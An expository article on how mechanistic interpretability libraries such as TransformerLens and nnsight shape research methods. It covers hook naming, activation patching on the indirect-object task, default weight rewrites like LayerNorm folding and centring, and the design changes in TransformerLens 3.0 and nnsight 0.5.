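# Interpretability software libraries as de facto methodological standards

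## What interpretability libraries do

An interpretability library is a software package for reading and changing the numbers inside a neural network while it runs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithms trained networks have learned, do much of their work with a few such packages, including TransformerLens, nnsight, pyvene, SAELens and circuit-tracer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides this work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. The library affects all three steps because it limits which parts a researcher can easily reach, supplies the code that alters them, and often produces the numbers reported in the paper.

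These choices spread with the packages and became standards in practice, although no committee wrote them down as rules. Readers can't tell from a published result whether a researcher followed one because it seemed the right way to test a claim or simply ran the same command as everyone else.

### A transformer in outline

A language model takes a text and scores every possible next token, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Nearly all current language models are transformers. The standard model for interpretability research is GPT-2 small, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019.

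The model first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. This sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which carries information between layers but does no processing itself.

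Layers come in pairs, or blocks: an attention layer, then an MLP (multilayer perceptron). GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, with 12 attention heads in each attention layer. A head moves information from one token position to another. At each position it computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from that position and every earlier one. The matches become weights, and the head uses them to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. The MLP works on each position separately and moves nothing between them. If *x* is the residual stream on its way into an attention layer and *h*ⱼ(*x*) is the output of head *j*, the stream on its way out is

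*x* + *h*₁(*x*) + *h*₂(*x*) + … + *h*₁₂(*x*),

and the MLP then adds a term of its own. Because the heads only ever add, a researcher can ask what one of them contributed.

Before each layer, GPT-2 normalises the residual stream by recentring the vector and rescaling it to a standard size, so the effect of one contribution to the sum depends somewhat on all the others. Some libraries fold the fixed part of this step into the neighbouring weights when they load a model.

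After the last block, a final normalisation and one more matrix turn the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates every logit and divides each result by their sum. Adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities, so a single logit means little by itself. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, since the probability of token *a* divided by that of token *b* equals *e* raised to the power logit(*a*) − logit(*b*).

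### Hooks, caches and Garcon

Each of these intermediate vectors is an activation. An ordinary program for running a model discards activations after using them. An interpretability researcher wants to save some of them, which is called caching, and to overwrite others during a run.

PyTorch, the programming framework behind most of this research, lets users read and change a network's intermediate outputs through forward hooks. PyTorch's page on *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* defines a forward hook as a function that runs each time a module (a building block of the network) has computed its output. The hook can copy the output, and if it returns a modified version, the network continues with that instead. The page covers hooks that attach to every module at once, and warns that this type is only for debugging and profiling.

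Dumas (2025) recalls in *nnterp* that early interpretability researchers wrote such hooks by hand. They first had to find the right module in each model's code, where names vary. GPT-2's layers are under `transformer.h`, for example, while those of Llama models are under `model.layers`. Researchers also had to remove each hook after use. Otherwise, a hook that zeroed an attention head in one experiment would go on zeroing it in the next, with no error message.

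Hand-written hooks in a notebook also stop working once a model is too large for one machine. Anthropic, an AI company, built an internal tool for such models and described it in *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), but did not release the code. Garcon ran the model on a server and offered named "probe points" inside it, such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation`. The researcher sent a small function to a probe point, where it could save the activation or replace it. Saved values came back in a dictionary keyed by probe point name. The function could also do calculations on the server, such as keeping only the ten inputs, out of millions, that most activated a neuron. The tool was about 1,000 lines of code. Anthropic's interpretability team soon used it for essentially all its work, even on models small enough for a notebook, partly because the interface was the same for every model.

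Neel Nanda, who had worked on that team, later wrote the public library TransformerLens and took its core features from Garcon, whose probe points became hook points. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes a hook point as a component that passes its input through unchanged and exists only so that a user can attach a function to it by name. One command runs the model and returns the logits and a cache of every named activation. Another attaches the user's functions for a single run, then removes them.

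### One patching experiment

The commonest use of this machinery is activation patching: replacing an activation from one run with the activation from another input, then measuring the change in output. The commonest example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced. The model reads

*When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to*

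and should continue with "Mary". A simple rule is enough: collect the names, drop the one that occurs twice, say the one that is left. The task is convenient because the answer is a single token and because a program can generate thousands of such sentences from templates (Wang and colleagues used 15).

A patching experiment needs a second prompt that differs from the original in one controlled respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, swap the repeated name to get "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the correct completion. This is the corrupted prompt, and the original is the clean prompt. The experiment takes three runs.

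1. Run the clean prompt and save one activation, say the residual stream after the sixth block at the second "John".
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the logits.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, and when the model reaches the sixth block, overwrite the vector at the same position (now the second "Mary") with the saved one.

The following logits are invented.

| Run | Logit for "Mary" | Logit for "John" | Logit difference |
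|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 11 | +4 |
| Corrupted | 11 | 15 | −4 |
| Patched | 14 | 12 | +2 |

The logit difference is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". In the clean run the model rates "Mary" about 55 times as probable as "John" (*e*⁴ ≈ 55), in the corrupted run the odds are reversed, and after the patch "Mary" leads again by about seven to one. Zhang and Nanda put such results on a scale on which 0 is the corrupted run and 1 the clean run:

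(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75.

Patching one vector at one position has restored three quarters of the behaviour, so that vector must carry much of the information about which name appeared twice. To test whether the vector is also necessary, a researcher would patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one.

A single patch gives little information about where else the information might be, so researchers repeat the experiment at every layer and position and plot the results. They patch positions separately because the residual stream is the later layers' only input, so replacing it at all positions at once would give a score of exactly 1 at any block.

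Wang and colleagues used patching and related methods to assemble a circuit, a subset of the model's components said to perform this task. It has 26 attention heads in seven groups, three of which do roughly what the simple rule requires. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and record that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads move this information to the last word and make later heads attend less to "John". Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. If this account is right, a sweep of patches should show large effects at the repeated name in the earlier blocks, and at the last word after the S-inhibition heads have acted.

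### What the code can fix

Four separate things in this experiment could come from a library instead of from the researcher.

Interpretability libraries name the places in a model where researchers can read or change activations. In TransformerLens, the residual stream after the sixth block has long been called `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` (blocks count from zero), so another researcher who reads that name knows which vector to look at. The names also show which places somebody thought worth reading. A quantity without a name takes extra work to reach, so people will study it less.

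Another is the procedure for intervening: which run supplies the activation, which run receives it, and what value is inserted when there is no second prompt. In 2023 Zhang and Nanda called activation patching a standard technique but found "little consensus" on its details. The terminology also varied. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for it. Zhang and Nanda call the prompt that receives the activation "corrupted", while *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, calls it the "target".

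When a library prints a particular measure by default, that also becomes the measure people compare. Dumas's nnterp, for instance, has a built-in function that returns the probabilities of words the user chooses to track. The choice of measure can affect how well a model appears to perform. Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56, prefers the correct name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and gives the correct name a mean probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the task. The prompts may differ, but much of the gap between 99.3% and 79.7% probably comes from the scoring, since beating one wrong name is easier than beating every other token in the vocabulary.

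Finally, libraries set the format of stored results. Garcon returned a dictionary, and TransformerLens returns a cache with its own hook names as keys. The circuit-tracer library, which Anthropic released in 2025, produces attribution graphs, which show how a model's internal features influence one another and can be displayed on the website Neuronpedia. The format limits what a second researcher can check, because they can compute a different measure from a file of logits but not from a file with one score per head.

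A library's names, procedures, measures and formats correspond fairly well to the four kinds of standard that a sociological review, *A World of Standards but not a Standard World* (Timmermans and Epstein, 2010), distinguishes. Terminological standards keep meanings stable between sites, procedural standards lay down steps, performance standards set outcomes, and design standards specify the properties of tools and products so that they fit together. The match is weakest for measures, because a performance standard usually includes a pass mark, such as a maximum rate of surgical complications, while a library that reports a logit difference does not set a minimum size for it.

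### Agreement and convenience

Researchers agree on methodology when they accept, for reasons they can state, that a procedure is a sound test of a given kind of claim. They may instead use the same procedure out of shared convenience, because it is available and others use it, even if they doubt that it is sound or have never considered the question.

Convenience in this sense is close to what philosophers call convention. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) summarises David Lewis's account, on which conventions are arbitrary patterns of behaviour that solve a coordination problem within a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that on most accounts conventions are "up to us", meaning that neither human nature nor the world settles them. A convention is enough for hook names, because whether the string is `hook_resid_post` or something else doesn't affect the truth of a finding,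 provided that everyone uses the same one. The choice between measuring a patch by logits or by probabilities is different, because one option may be better evidence than the other.

People can also cooperate well on a shared method without sharing the reasons for it. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied a zoology museum in Berkeley whose director, Joseph Grinnell, persuaded amateur collectors to record the habitat and time of capture of every specimen in a standard notebook. The collectors needed no theory of evolution to do this. Star and Griesemer argue that standardising methods differs from standardising theory because it tells people how to do the work without telling them why. But Grinnell himself wanted the records because he wanted to know what limits the range of a species, and a specimen without a location was useless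 for that. Similarly, a library user who cannot defend a setting may still be relying on somebody who can. This should count as a weak form of agreement if the defence exists and the user could find it.

Four tests help to tell the two apart.

The simplest test is whether users give reasons for their choice. "It is the usual metric" is not the right kind of reason, because it would apply equally to any metric that happened to be usual. Heimersheim and Nanda give a better one for the logit difference. Components add to the residual stream, so a component shifts the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount, while the same shift can change a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They also point out that a patch that merely damages the model will lower the wrong answer's logit, which looks like progress. In the invented example, a patch that left the two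 names with equal logits would score 0.5. A lack of stated reasons is harder to interpret, because scientists seldom defend a method that everyone in their field already accepts.

Another test is whether users would keep their choice if switching took no effort. Learning a second library takes weeks and old code has to keep running, so people may stay with an option they no longer prefer, which economists call lock-in. Nobody can observe effortless switching directly. The closest case is a setting that users can change with one word, which takes almost no effort beyond thinking about whether to change it.

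When a library changes a default, users' responses can indicate whether they had reasons for the old setting. Those who did should notice the change and either restore the old setting or explain why the new one is better, while those who didn't will adopt the new default and report the new numbers as they reported the old. Some users will adopt it because they trust the maintainers' judgement, so this test works best where the maintainers published their reasons and users had a chance to respond.

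It also matters whether conclusions hold when the tool or setting changes. Checking this tests the findings but gives no direct evidence of anyone's motives. If researchers find the same heads under every reasonable measure, it hardly matters that they chose their measure out of habit. Otherwise, anyone who reports those heads should justify the measure. A comparison between tools is informative only if the tools are sufficiently independent. For example, nnterp is a thin layer on top of nnsight, so an error in nnsight would appear in both.

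## TransformerLens and its default weight changes

TransformerLens began as EasyTransformer, which Nanda wrote after leaving Anthropic to do independent research. In the TransformerLens README, Nanda recalls being "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". There was good software for using and training models, but very little for looking inside them. Wang and colleagues based their code for the IOI circuit on EasyTransformer, so the field's most familiar example developed alongside the library. The library was renamed when it introduced breaking changes, and in an early version of the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* Nanda included a command for installing the old library, for users with legacy code.

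In TransformerLens' current notebook, Nanda writes that the library is meant to shorten the wait between thinking of an experiment and seeing its result, and so "make it easy for research to feel like play". Most of the library's early design choices suit that aim better than they suit working with large models or exactly reproducing other people's code.

### One transformer for every model

Most open models run on code from Hugging Face, a company whose `transformers` package has a separate implementation of each architecture. Weights are fairly easy to extract from these implementations, but activations are much harder, according to the code comments in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026). This is partly because a PyTorch hook attaches to a module and gives access only to its inputs and outputs, so an attention pattern computed inside the module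 can be inaccessible.

Nanda therefore wrote a single transformer, `HookedTransformer`, and a loader that copies each supported model's weights into it. It computes the same function as GPT-2, but stores the query, key and value weights in three matrices instead of one, with a separate slice of each for every head. Intermediate results pass through hook points. Analysis code written for one model then runs on others. In the notebook, Nanda searches GPT-2 small for induction heads (heads that help the model continue a repeated sequence) and repeats the search on the smaller DistilGPT-2 after changing little more than the model's name.

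The shared layout also gave every model the same hook names. `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream entering the first block, `blocks.0.hook_resid_mid` is the stream between attention and MLP, and `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` holds the attention weights. GPT-2 small has 17 hook points in each block and 208 altogether. A few others exist only if the user turns them on. One is `attn.hook_result`, the separate output of each head, which a researcher needs to measure how much a single head contributed.

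These names have spread to software that shares no code with TransformerLens. The library candle-mi, written in Rust, copies the naming convention in its *hooks.rs* file, so `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern` means the same thing there. It also adds names for RWKV, a recurrent architecture without ordinary attention, such as `blocks.5.rwkv.hook_state`. But attention scores before the softmax (the step that turns scores into weights) are called `attn.hook_attn_scores` in TransformerLens and `attn.hook_scores` in candle-mi. Someone who types the TransformerLens name in candle-mi gets no error at that point, because candle-mi accepts any unknown string as a custom hook point. Nobody maintains the convention separately from the libraries that use it, so small differences like this one can persist.

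### Folding LayerNorm

`HookedTransformer` also rewrites a model's weights when it loads them. These changes preserve the model's output probabilities, apart from rounding error, but some alter the activations at the hook points.

The first rewrite concerns LayerNorm, the normalisation step that GPT-2 applies whenever a layer reads the residual stream. For a vector *x* it has four stages:

1. Subtract the mean: *x*₁ = *x* − mean(*x*).
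2. Divide by the root mean square: *x*₂ = *x*₁ / √mean(*x*₁²).
3. Multiply each coordinate by a learned scale: *x*₃ = *x*₂ · *w*.
4. Add a learned bias: *x*₄ = *x*₃ + *b*.

A linear layer with weights *W* and bias *c* always comes next. Stages 3 and 4 are linear too, so they can merge with it:

*x*₄*W* + *c* = *x*₂(*D**W*) + (*bW* + *c*),

where *D* is the diagonal matrix with the numbers *w* on its diagonal. The library stores *DW* as the new weights and *bW* + *c* as the new bias, and keeps only the first two stages of LayerNorm. This is called folding.

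Suppose the normalised vector is (1, −1), the scale is (2, 0.5), the bias is (1, 0), and the next layer is one neuron with weights (3, 4) and no bias. The original model multiplies by the scale to get (2, −0.5), adds the bias to get (3, −0.5), and then computes the neuron's value as 3 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 7. After folding, the neuron has weights (6, 2) and bias 3, and it computes 6 − 2 + 3 = 7 from (1, −1). The neuron's value is the same, but the vector that enters the layer is (1, −1) instead of (3, −0.5).

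The library's explanatory notes, *further comments*, give a reason for folding: "it never makes sense to think of W and w_ln as separate objects" (w_ln is the learned scale). Folding matters in practice for direct logit attribution, a method that estimates how much each component pushed the model towards a given token. The researcher multiplies the vector that a component added to the stream by the token's column of the final matrix, the unembedding. In an unfolded model, this calculation leaves out the final LayerNorm's scale, and according to the code comments the results "will be misleading and may be incorrect".

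Folding can also reveal structure. GPT-2 has no bias on its output layer, but its final LayerNorm has one, and folding turns it into a list with one number per token in the vocabulary. These numbers roughly track how common each token is. When Nanda sorted the list in the notebook, common tokens were at the top (a comma gets +7.03 and " the" +6.98) and " RandomRedditor" was near the bottom at −3.83.

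This table affects the IOI task. Its values are 2.90 for " John" and 1.60 for " Mary", a bias of 1.30 that makes John about 3.7 times as likely as Mary before the model processes any input. Nanda puts this at about a third of the effect of the whole IOI circuit. The bias also helps to explain an asymmetry in the notebook's patching example, where the logit difference (John minus Mary) is +4.28 on the prompt whose answer is John and −2.74 on the prompt whose answer is Mary. An unbiased model would give two figures of equal size. These favour John by 0.77 on average, and the bias of 1.30 is more than enough to account for that.

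### Centring what the layers write

LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the residual stream vector, so a layer that reads the stream through LayerNorm never receives the mean. This subtraction removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1) and leaves a vector in a space with one fewer dimension. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so its layers can use 767.

The library removes the unused dimension in advance. It subtracts the mean from each row of every matrix that writes to the residual stream (the token and position embeddings and the output matrices of the attention and MLP layers). It does the same to the output biases. Each vector written to the stream then has a mean of zero, and so does their sum. LayerNorm's mean subtraction therefore has no effect, and the layers receive exactly the same inputs as before.

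The stream itself does change, and so does any measure that researchers take directly on it. For example, the vectors (2, 4, 9) and (9, 4, 2) each have a squared length of 4 + 16 + 81 = 101, and their dot product is 18 + 16 + 18 = 52, so their cosine similarity is 52/101 ≈ 0.51. Both have a mean of 5, and centring them gives (−3, −1, 4) and (4, −1, −3). The squared lengths are now 26 and the dot product is −12 + 1 − 12 = −23, so the cosine similarity is −23/26 ≈ −0.88. LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway, so layers that read the two vectors through it receive nearly opposite inputs with or without the centring.

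The effect is usually far smaller in a real model. If a fraction *s* of each vector's squared length lies along (1, 1, …, 1), in the same direction for both, then

cosine before = *s* + (1 − *s*) × cosine after.

In the example, *s* is 75/101, or 74%. A randomly oriented vector in 768 dimensions has on average only 1/768 of its squared length along any given line, and at that value of *s* centring changes the cosine by less than 0.003. But trained models don't produce random vectors, and a model whose activations were mostly positive could show a much larger change. A researcher who relies on cosines can check by loading the model with and without centring.

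Many newer models, including Llama, use RMSNorm, which skips stage 1 and only rescales, so the mean of its input affects its output. LayerNorm without its learned parameters turns both (2, 4, 9) and its centred version (−3, −1, 4) into (−1.02, −0.34, 1.36). RMSNorm gives this result only for the centred vector, and turns the original into (0.34, 0.69, 1.55). Centring the writing weights of a Llama model would therefore change its predictions. Folding the scale is still safe, but according to the documentation of TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module, users should switch off the parts of the folding function that handle biases and that centre the reading weights.

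The library's notes prove that centring is harmless for LayerNorm models but give little reason to think it helps. Their answer to why removing this dimension is useful is "I have no idea! I'm not convinced it is...". That remark may be about LayerNorm's own subtraction rather than the library's setting. Either way, the case for centring by default is weaker than the case for folding, without which a named method gives wrong answers.

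### Centring the unembedding

The library also subtracts the average unembedding vector over all tokens from each token's unembedding vector, which shifts every logit at a given position by the same amount. If a vocabulary of three tokens has logits (5, 3, 1), the centred logits are (2, 0, −2). The probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2% in both cases, and the gap between the first two logits is still 2.

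Logit differences are the same with or without this step, but the logit of the correct token alone can change. According to the documentation, the step is useful when researchers study how components contribute to logits because "we'll be less misled by components that just add something to every logit". Such a component looks important in the raw numbers but has no effect on what the model predicts.

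This step is also invalid for some models. Google's Gemma 2 passes its logits through a soft cap, a curve that flattens large values. With a cap of 30, logits of 20 and 10 become 17.5 and 9.6, a gap of 7.8. Subtracting 15 from both first gives 5.0 and −5.0, a gap of 9.9. `HookedTransformer` switches centring off for capped models and prints a warning. It also does not fold or centre the weights of OLMo 2, which normalises each layer's output instead of its input. The same command with the same defaults therefore produces residual streams in different coordinates for GPT-2 and OLMo 2.

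### Ablations on rewritten weights

The release notes for version 3.0 list these three defaults, but the loading function has a fourth, for value biases. Each head adds a fixed bias to its value vectors before it averages them. Since attention weights sum to 1, averaging leaves the bias unchanged, and the head adds the same constant to the stream on every input. The library sets the value biases to zero and adds the sum of these constants to the attention layer's output bias.

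| Default | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Folding LayerNorm | Weights of the layers that read the stream; the normalised vector that enters them | Residual stream, queries, keys, values, attention patterns, neurons, logits |
| Centring writing weights | Residual stream; vectors that heads and MLPs add to it; their lengths and cosines | Everything that a layer computes after LayerNorm, including logits |
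| Centring the unembedding | Every logit, by one shared amount per position | Logit differences, probabilities, all earlier activations |
| Folding value biases | Value vectors; each head's output, by a constant | The attention layer's total output and everything after it |

The last column describes a model that runs without intervention. If a researcher intervenes, the raw and rewritten models can behave differently, and the value biases are the clearest example. Suppose a head adds (3, 1) to the stream, of which (1, 1) comes from its value bias. Zeroing the head in the raw model removes all of (3, 1). In the rewritten model, zeroing the head removes only (2, 0), because the layer adds the (1, 1) separately. Later layers then receive different inputs in the two models, so the final probabilities can differ.

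In one such experiment in Nanda's notebook, zeroing the value vectors of one head in the first block raises the model's loss on a sentence from 3.999 to 5.453. Anyone who repeats this on raw weights also deletes the head's value bias, and may get a different loss. Activation patching avoids this problem because the clean and corrupted runs contain the same constant, which cancels. Replacing a head's output with its average avoids it for the same reason.

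Neither version of the zero ablation is clearly better. A constant carries no information about the input, so a researcher who wants to know what the head contributes on a given sentence would leave it in. But zero is a somewhat arbitrary replacement, and the default partly determines what the ablation means without the user having to think about it.

The defaults also include only some of the rewrites that preserve a model's predictions. A head's queries and keys affect its attention pattern only through their dot products, so the library could rotate both in the same way without changing the output. It has an option that does something similar to give the head's matrices a tidier form, but the documentation calls this option experimental, and it is off by default. Mathematical equivalence alone therefore can't explain why the other rewrites are defaults. The documentation gives reasons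 for those involving folding, the unembedding and the value biases.

Users could always load a model without any of the default weight changes by calling `from_pretrained_no_processing`, which takes two extra words to type. That is too little effort to explain why someone kept the defaults, though they may not have known the defaults existed.

### The beginning-of-sequence token

TransformerLens also changes the model's input by default, putting a beginning-of-sequence token in front of any text the user passes in. For GPT-2, this is the marker that separated documents during training. The nine words "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" become ten tokens. Hugging Face's GPT-2 tokenizer doesn't add this token, so the same sentence gives different activations and predictions in the two packages. The token affects predictions more than any of the weight changes do.

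An attention head's weights must sum to 1, so even when nothing relevant is available, the weight has to go somewhere, and many heads put it on the first position. If an ordinary word is there, the heads tend to lose the information it carries, which would be a problem for "John" in a prompt that opened with "John and Mary". A marker with no content of its own can take that position instead. According to the code comments, adding it "empirically seems to give better results", even for models that weren't trained with such a token at the start of a text, but the comments cite no measurements.

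Users can override the setting for a model or for a single call, and some models have their own default. For BLOOM, a multilingual model, no marker is added by default. A common mistake is to convert part of a prompt into tokens separately, for instance to find where a name occurs, and forget that this adds another marker, which shifts every position by one. According to the code comments, errors of this kind "usually trace back here".

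The default has also broken a model. Alibaba's Qwen models have no beginning-of-sequence token, so when contributors added Qwen2.5-VL to the library in the summer of 2026, the code used the token that ends a conversational turn instead. The change log of TransformerLens (*A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*) records that the 3-billion-parameter version then generated no text until the contributors turned the default off.

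### Version 3.0

The weight defaults stayed the same for several years. In mid-2024, Meyer's *TransformerLens 2.0* introduced semantic versioning, a convention under which code that works with one release should keep working until the first digit of the version number changes. The TransformerLens release list shows that the first digit was still 2 in June 2025, at version 2.16.1.

The next major version came out on 17 April 2026. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) presented a new way of loading models called TransformerBridge. It keeps Hugging Face's implementation and wraps it in an adapter that records which parts of the original model are the embedding, the attention layers, and so on, and attaches hook points to them. `HookedTransformer` still works, but the next major version will remove it, according to a notice in TransformerLens' *Model Tables*.

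Two changes matter for anyone comparing results. The bridge does not change the weights by default, so logits and activations match Hugging Face's. Users who want the old behaviour can call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading, which applies all four rewrites. The hooks are also renamed so that each component has a `hook_in` and a `hook_out`, and `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is now `blocks.0.hook_in`. The old names still work as aliases, though Larson mentions removing them in version 4.0. candle-mi's names follow the old convention.

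The reasons Larson gives are mostly about upkeep. Support for new models had been the "single biggest pain point" of the earlier versions. Somebody had to rewrite each new architecture inside the library, so support fell behind the models people wanted to study. Version 2.0 covered about two dozen model families. The bridge started with 48 architectures and 9,000 models.

One of the reasons does bear on method. Larson writes that under the old design "any divergence from the HuggingFace version was a latent source of bugs". If a researcher studies a faulty copy of Llama, the findings may not apply to Llama itself. Wrapping the original model reduces that risk and makes automatic checks simple, because the maintainers can compare each adapter's output with the output of the model it wraps.

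None of this is an argument about folding or centring. Under the heading "Weight processing is now opt-in", Larson describes the end of automatic processing, what the bridge does and how to undo it, but not why raw weights are better to study. The TransformerLens migration guide calls it "the biggest behavioral change" and also gives no reason specific to it. The change most likely follows from the new design, since a wrapper meant to match the original model can't start by editing it. The guide names direct logit attribution as a use that may still need the old processing. On this evidence, the maintainers changed the default for maintenance and fidelity, and their earlier methodological arguments still stand.

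Larson's explanation of the version number fits this reading. Larson writes that the jump to 3.0 was necessary because the release removed some old functions and loading options, and doesn't mention the weight defaults. This is strictly correct, because `HookedTransformer` still folds and centres weights as before, and only the newly recommended function behaves differently. But versioning rules are meant to keep code from failing, and a user who switches to the new function computes cosine similarities or zero ablations on different weights without seeing an error message.

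What users do after this change of default is weak evidence of whether they had reasons for the old one, because the README and the migration guide give different instructions. The README's quick-start example loads GPT-2 through the bridge and gets activations from the raw weights. The migration guide's full example calls compatibility mode first. Newcomers who copy the README and experienced users who copy the guide will end up with different residual streams, even if neither group has thought about LayerNorm. Readers can't tell which weights a paper used if it says only "we used TransformerLens 3".

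TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` as the new name for both `hook_resid_mid` and `hook_attn_out`. These were separate quantities in the old library. `hook_attn_out` was what the attention layer adds to the residual stream, and `hook_resid_mid` was the whole stream after that addition. The document also equates `hook_scale`, which used to be a single number per token, with `hook_normalized`, a full vector. At least some of these entries must be wrong, though the mistake may be only in the documentation. A user can test the first pair by checking whether `hook_resid_mid` minus `hook_resid_pre` equals `hook_attn_out`.

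### Later releases

Version 3.1.0 was available by early May 2026. By early September, the library supported more than 15,000 models in over 140 families, according to the README. Much of that growth came from one large set of adapters on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is listed as co-author. The library could also once again split a model across several GPUs, which the first bridge could not do, and it still used raw weights by default.

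The change log for this period shows how much the old rewrites depended on GPT-2's design. Contributors disabled folding for NVIDIA's Nemotron models because their LayerNorm multiplies by the stored scale plus one, so folding in the stored scale alone would give the wrong result. For a decoder based on ModernBERT, they disabled both folding and the centring of writing weights because its first block reads the residual stream without normalising it. The normalisation in nanochat, a small open model, has no learned scale, so there is nothing to fold.

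Wrapping the original model has not removed every source of divergence, because the bridge recomputes attention for many architectures to expose attention patterns. When contributors added Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, this recomputation encoded token positions as Llama does, and some logits were off by up to 13.6 until the contributors corrected it. For architectures that are harder to reproduce, the bridge uses Hugging Face's attention code.

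Compatibility mode also had faults. It crashed on some of the GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai. On StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, it ran without crashing but shifted log-probabilities by up to 0.03. This failure is more worrying because the rewrites are meant to leave probabilities unchanged. Contributors fixed both faults. On VaultGemma, a Google model, compatibility mode moved logits by 9.6 even with every rewrite turned off. The contributors excluded that model from the relevant tests and noted the problem for later. The routine checks had missed the GLM and StarCoder2 errors because the only tests that turn on compatibility mode need a `HookedTransformer` version of the model for comparison, and the contributors had run the checks without one.

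## nnsight and nnterp

The library nnsight leaves the original model as it is, as TransformerLens began to do in 2026. It runs the model's existing code, whether written by Hugging Face or anyone else, and lets the user read and change values during the run. The drawback is that users have to know how each model's code is organised.

A team at Northeastern University develops nnsight together with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs large models for researchers. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) sets three requirements for the pair. Experiment code should be separate from the code that runs the model. Users should be able to express anything they could do in PyTorch on their own machine. Several people's experiments should be able to share one running copy of a model. The requirements do not cover how a model's parts are named.

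### Three neurons in a Llama model

The paper's main example changes three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 32 blocks. Slightly rewritten, the code is:

```python
with llama.trace("The truth is the"):
    down_proj.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    result = llama.output.save()
```

`down_proj` is short for `llama.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj`, the last matrix of the MLP in the 17th block. Its input has 14,336 numbers, one per neuron, and the second line sets three of them to 10 at the last token. The model's answer then flips, for example from "truth" to "lie". This example illustrates the software, but it is little evidence about how Llama represents truth because it uses only one prompt and one value.

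The `with` line opens a tracing context. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, the indented lines did not act on the model when Python reached them, because the model had not started and `down_proj.input` had no value yet. nnsight used them to build an intervention graph, a record of what to do once the model ran:

1. When the user loads the model, nnsight wraps every module in an object that has an `.input` and an `.output`.
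2. Reading `down_proj.input` returns a placeholder, or proxy, and adds an operation to the graph: fetch this value when it exists.
3. The assignment adds an operation that overwrites three entries. The last line adds two more, one to fetch the model's output and one to keep it.
4. When Python leaves the block, nnsight attaches PyTorch hooks to the two modules that the user mentioned and starts the model.
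5. When the run reaches `down_proj`, the hook carries out the first part of the graph and gives the matrix the altered vector. The run continues to the end, where the other hook fetches the output.
6. nnsight removes the hooks and returns what the user saved. It deletes every other value as soon as no remaining operation needs it.

The formal definition starts from the model's own computation, a directed graph with two kinds of node: values *V* and operations *A*. Every arrow leads either from a value to an operation that uses it or from an operation to the value it produces. An intervention is a second graph of the same kind, with values *V*′ and operations *A*′, and two sets of arrows connect it to the first:

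getters ⊆ *V* × *A*′ and setters ⊆ *V*′ × *A*.

In the example, a getter passes the neuron vector from the model to the overwriting operation, and a setter passes the result back to the multiplication by `down_proj`. Another getter passes the final output to the saving operation.

The combined graph must not contain a loop, so an intervention can't read a value that depends on its own change. For example, a user can't set the three neurons to a number computed from the same run's final logits, because those logits depend on the neurons. The edit and the save are separate interventions, so the save can read an output that the edit changed.

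Plain PyTorch hooks make the same edit in six lines instead of three, so the saving in code is small. The graph's larger advantage was that it represented an experiment as data, which a researcher could store, keep under version control or send to another computer.

### From graphs to threads

The graph made ordinary programming awkward. An `if` statement has to test a value, and a placeholder has none. NNsight's 2024 documentation therefore lists a special context for conditions, another for loops, and traceable substitutes for Python's built-in functions.

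The team presented the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in late April 2025. Eight weeks later, NDIF (2025) announced a prerelease of nnsight 0.5, saying it had "no more proxies!" and could run any code inside the tracing context.

According to the page for version 0.6.2 of NDIF's *nnsight*, the replacement captures the source code of the block before Python executes it and runs it in a separate thread (a second sequence of instructions within the same program). When the code reaches `down_proj.input`, the thread waits until the model reaches that point and a hook supplies the real tensor (PyTorch's term for an array of numbers). The model then waits until the code needs another value or finishes. Because the values are real, `if`, `for` and `print` work as usual. The current release, version 0.8.4 from November 2026, still works this way.

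Threads brought a new requirement that users request values in the order the model computes them. Code that reads layer 5 and then layer 2 fails because layer 2 has already run. Activation patching between two prompts in one batch also requires a "barrier", according to NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide*, because both prompts use the same module. The barrier holds the second prompt's code until the first prompt's code has its activation. Without it, Python stops with an error.

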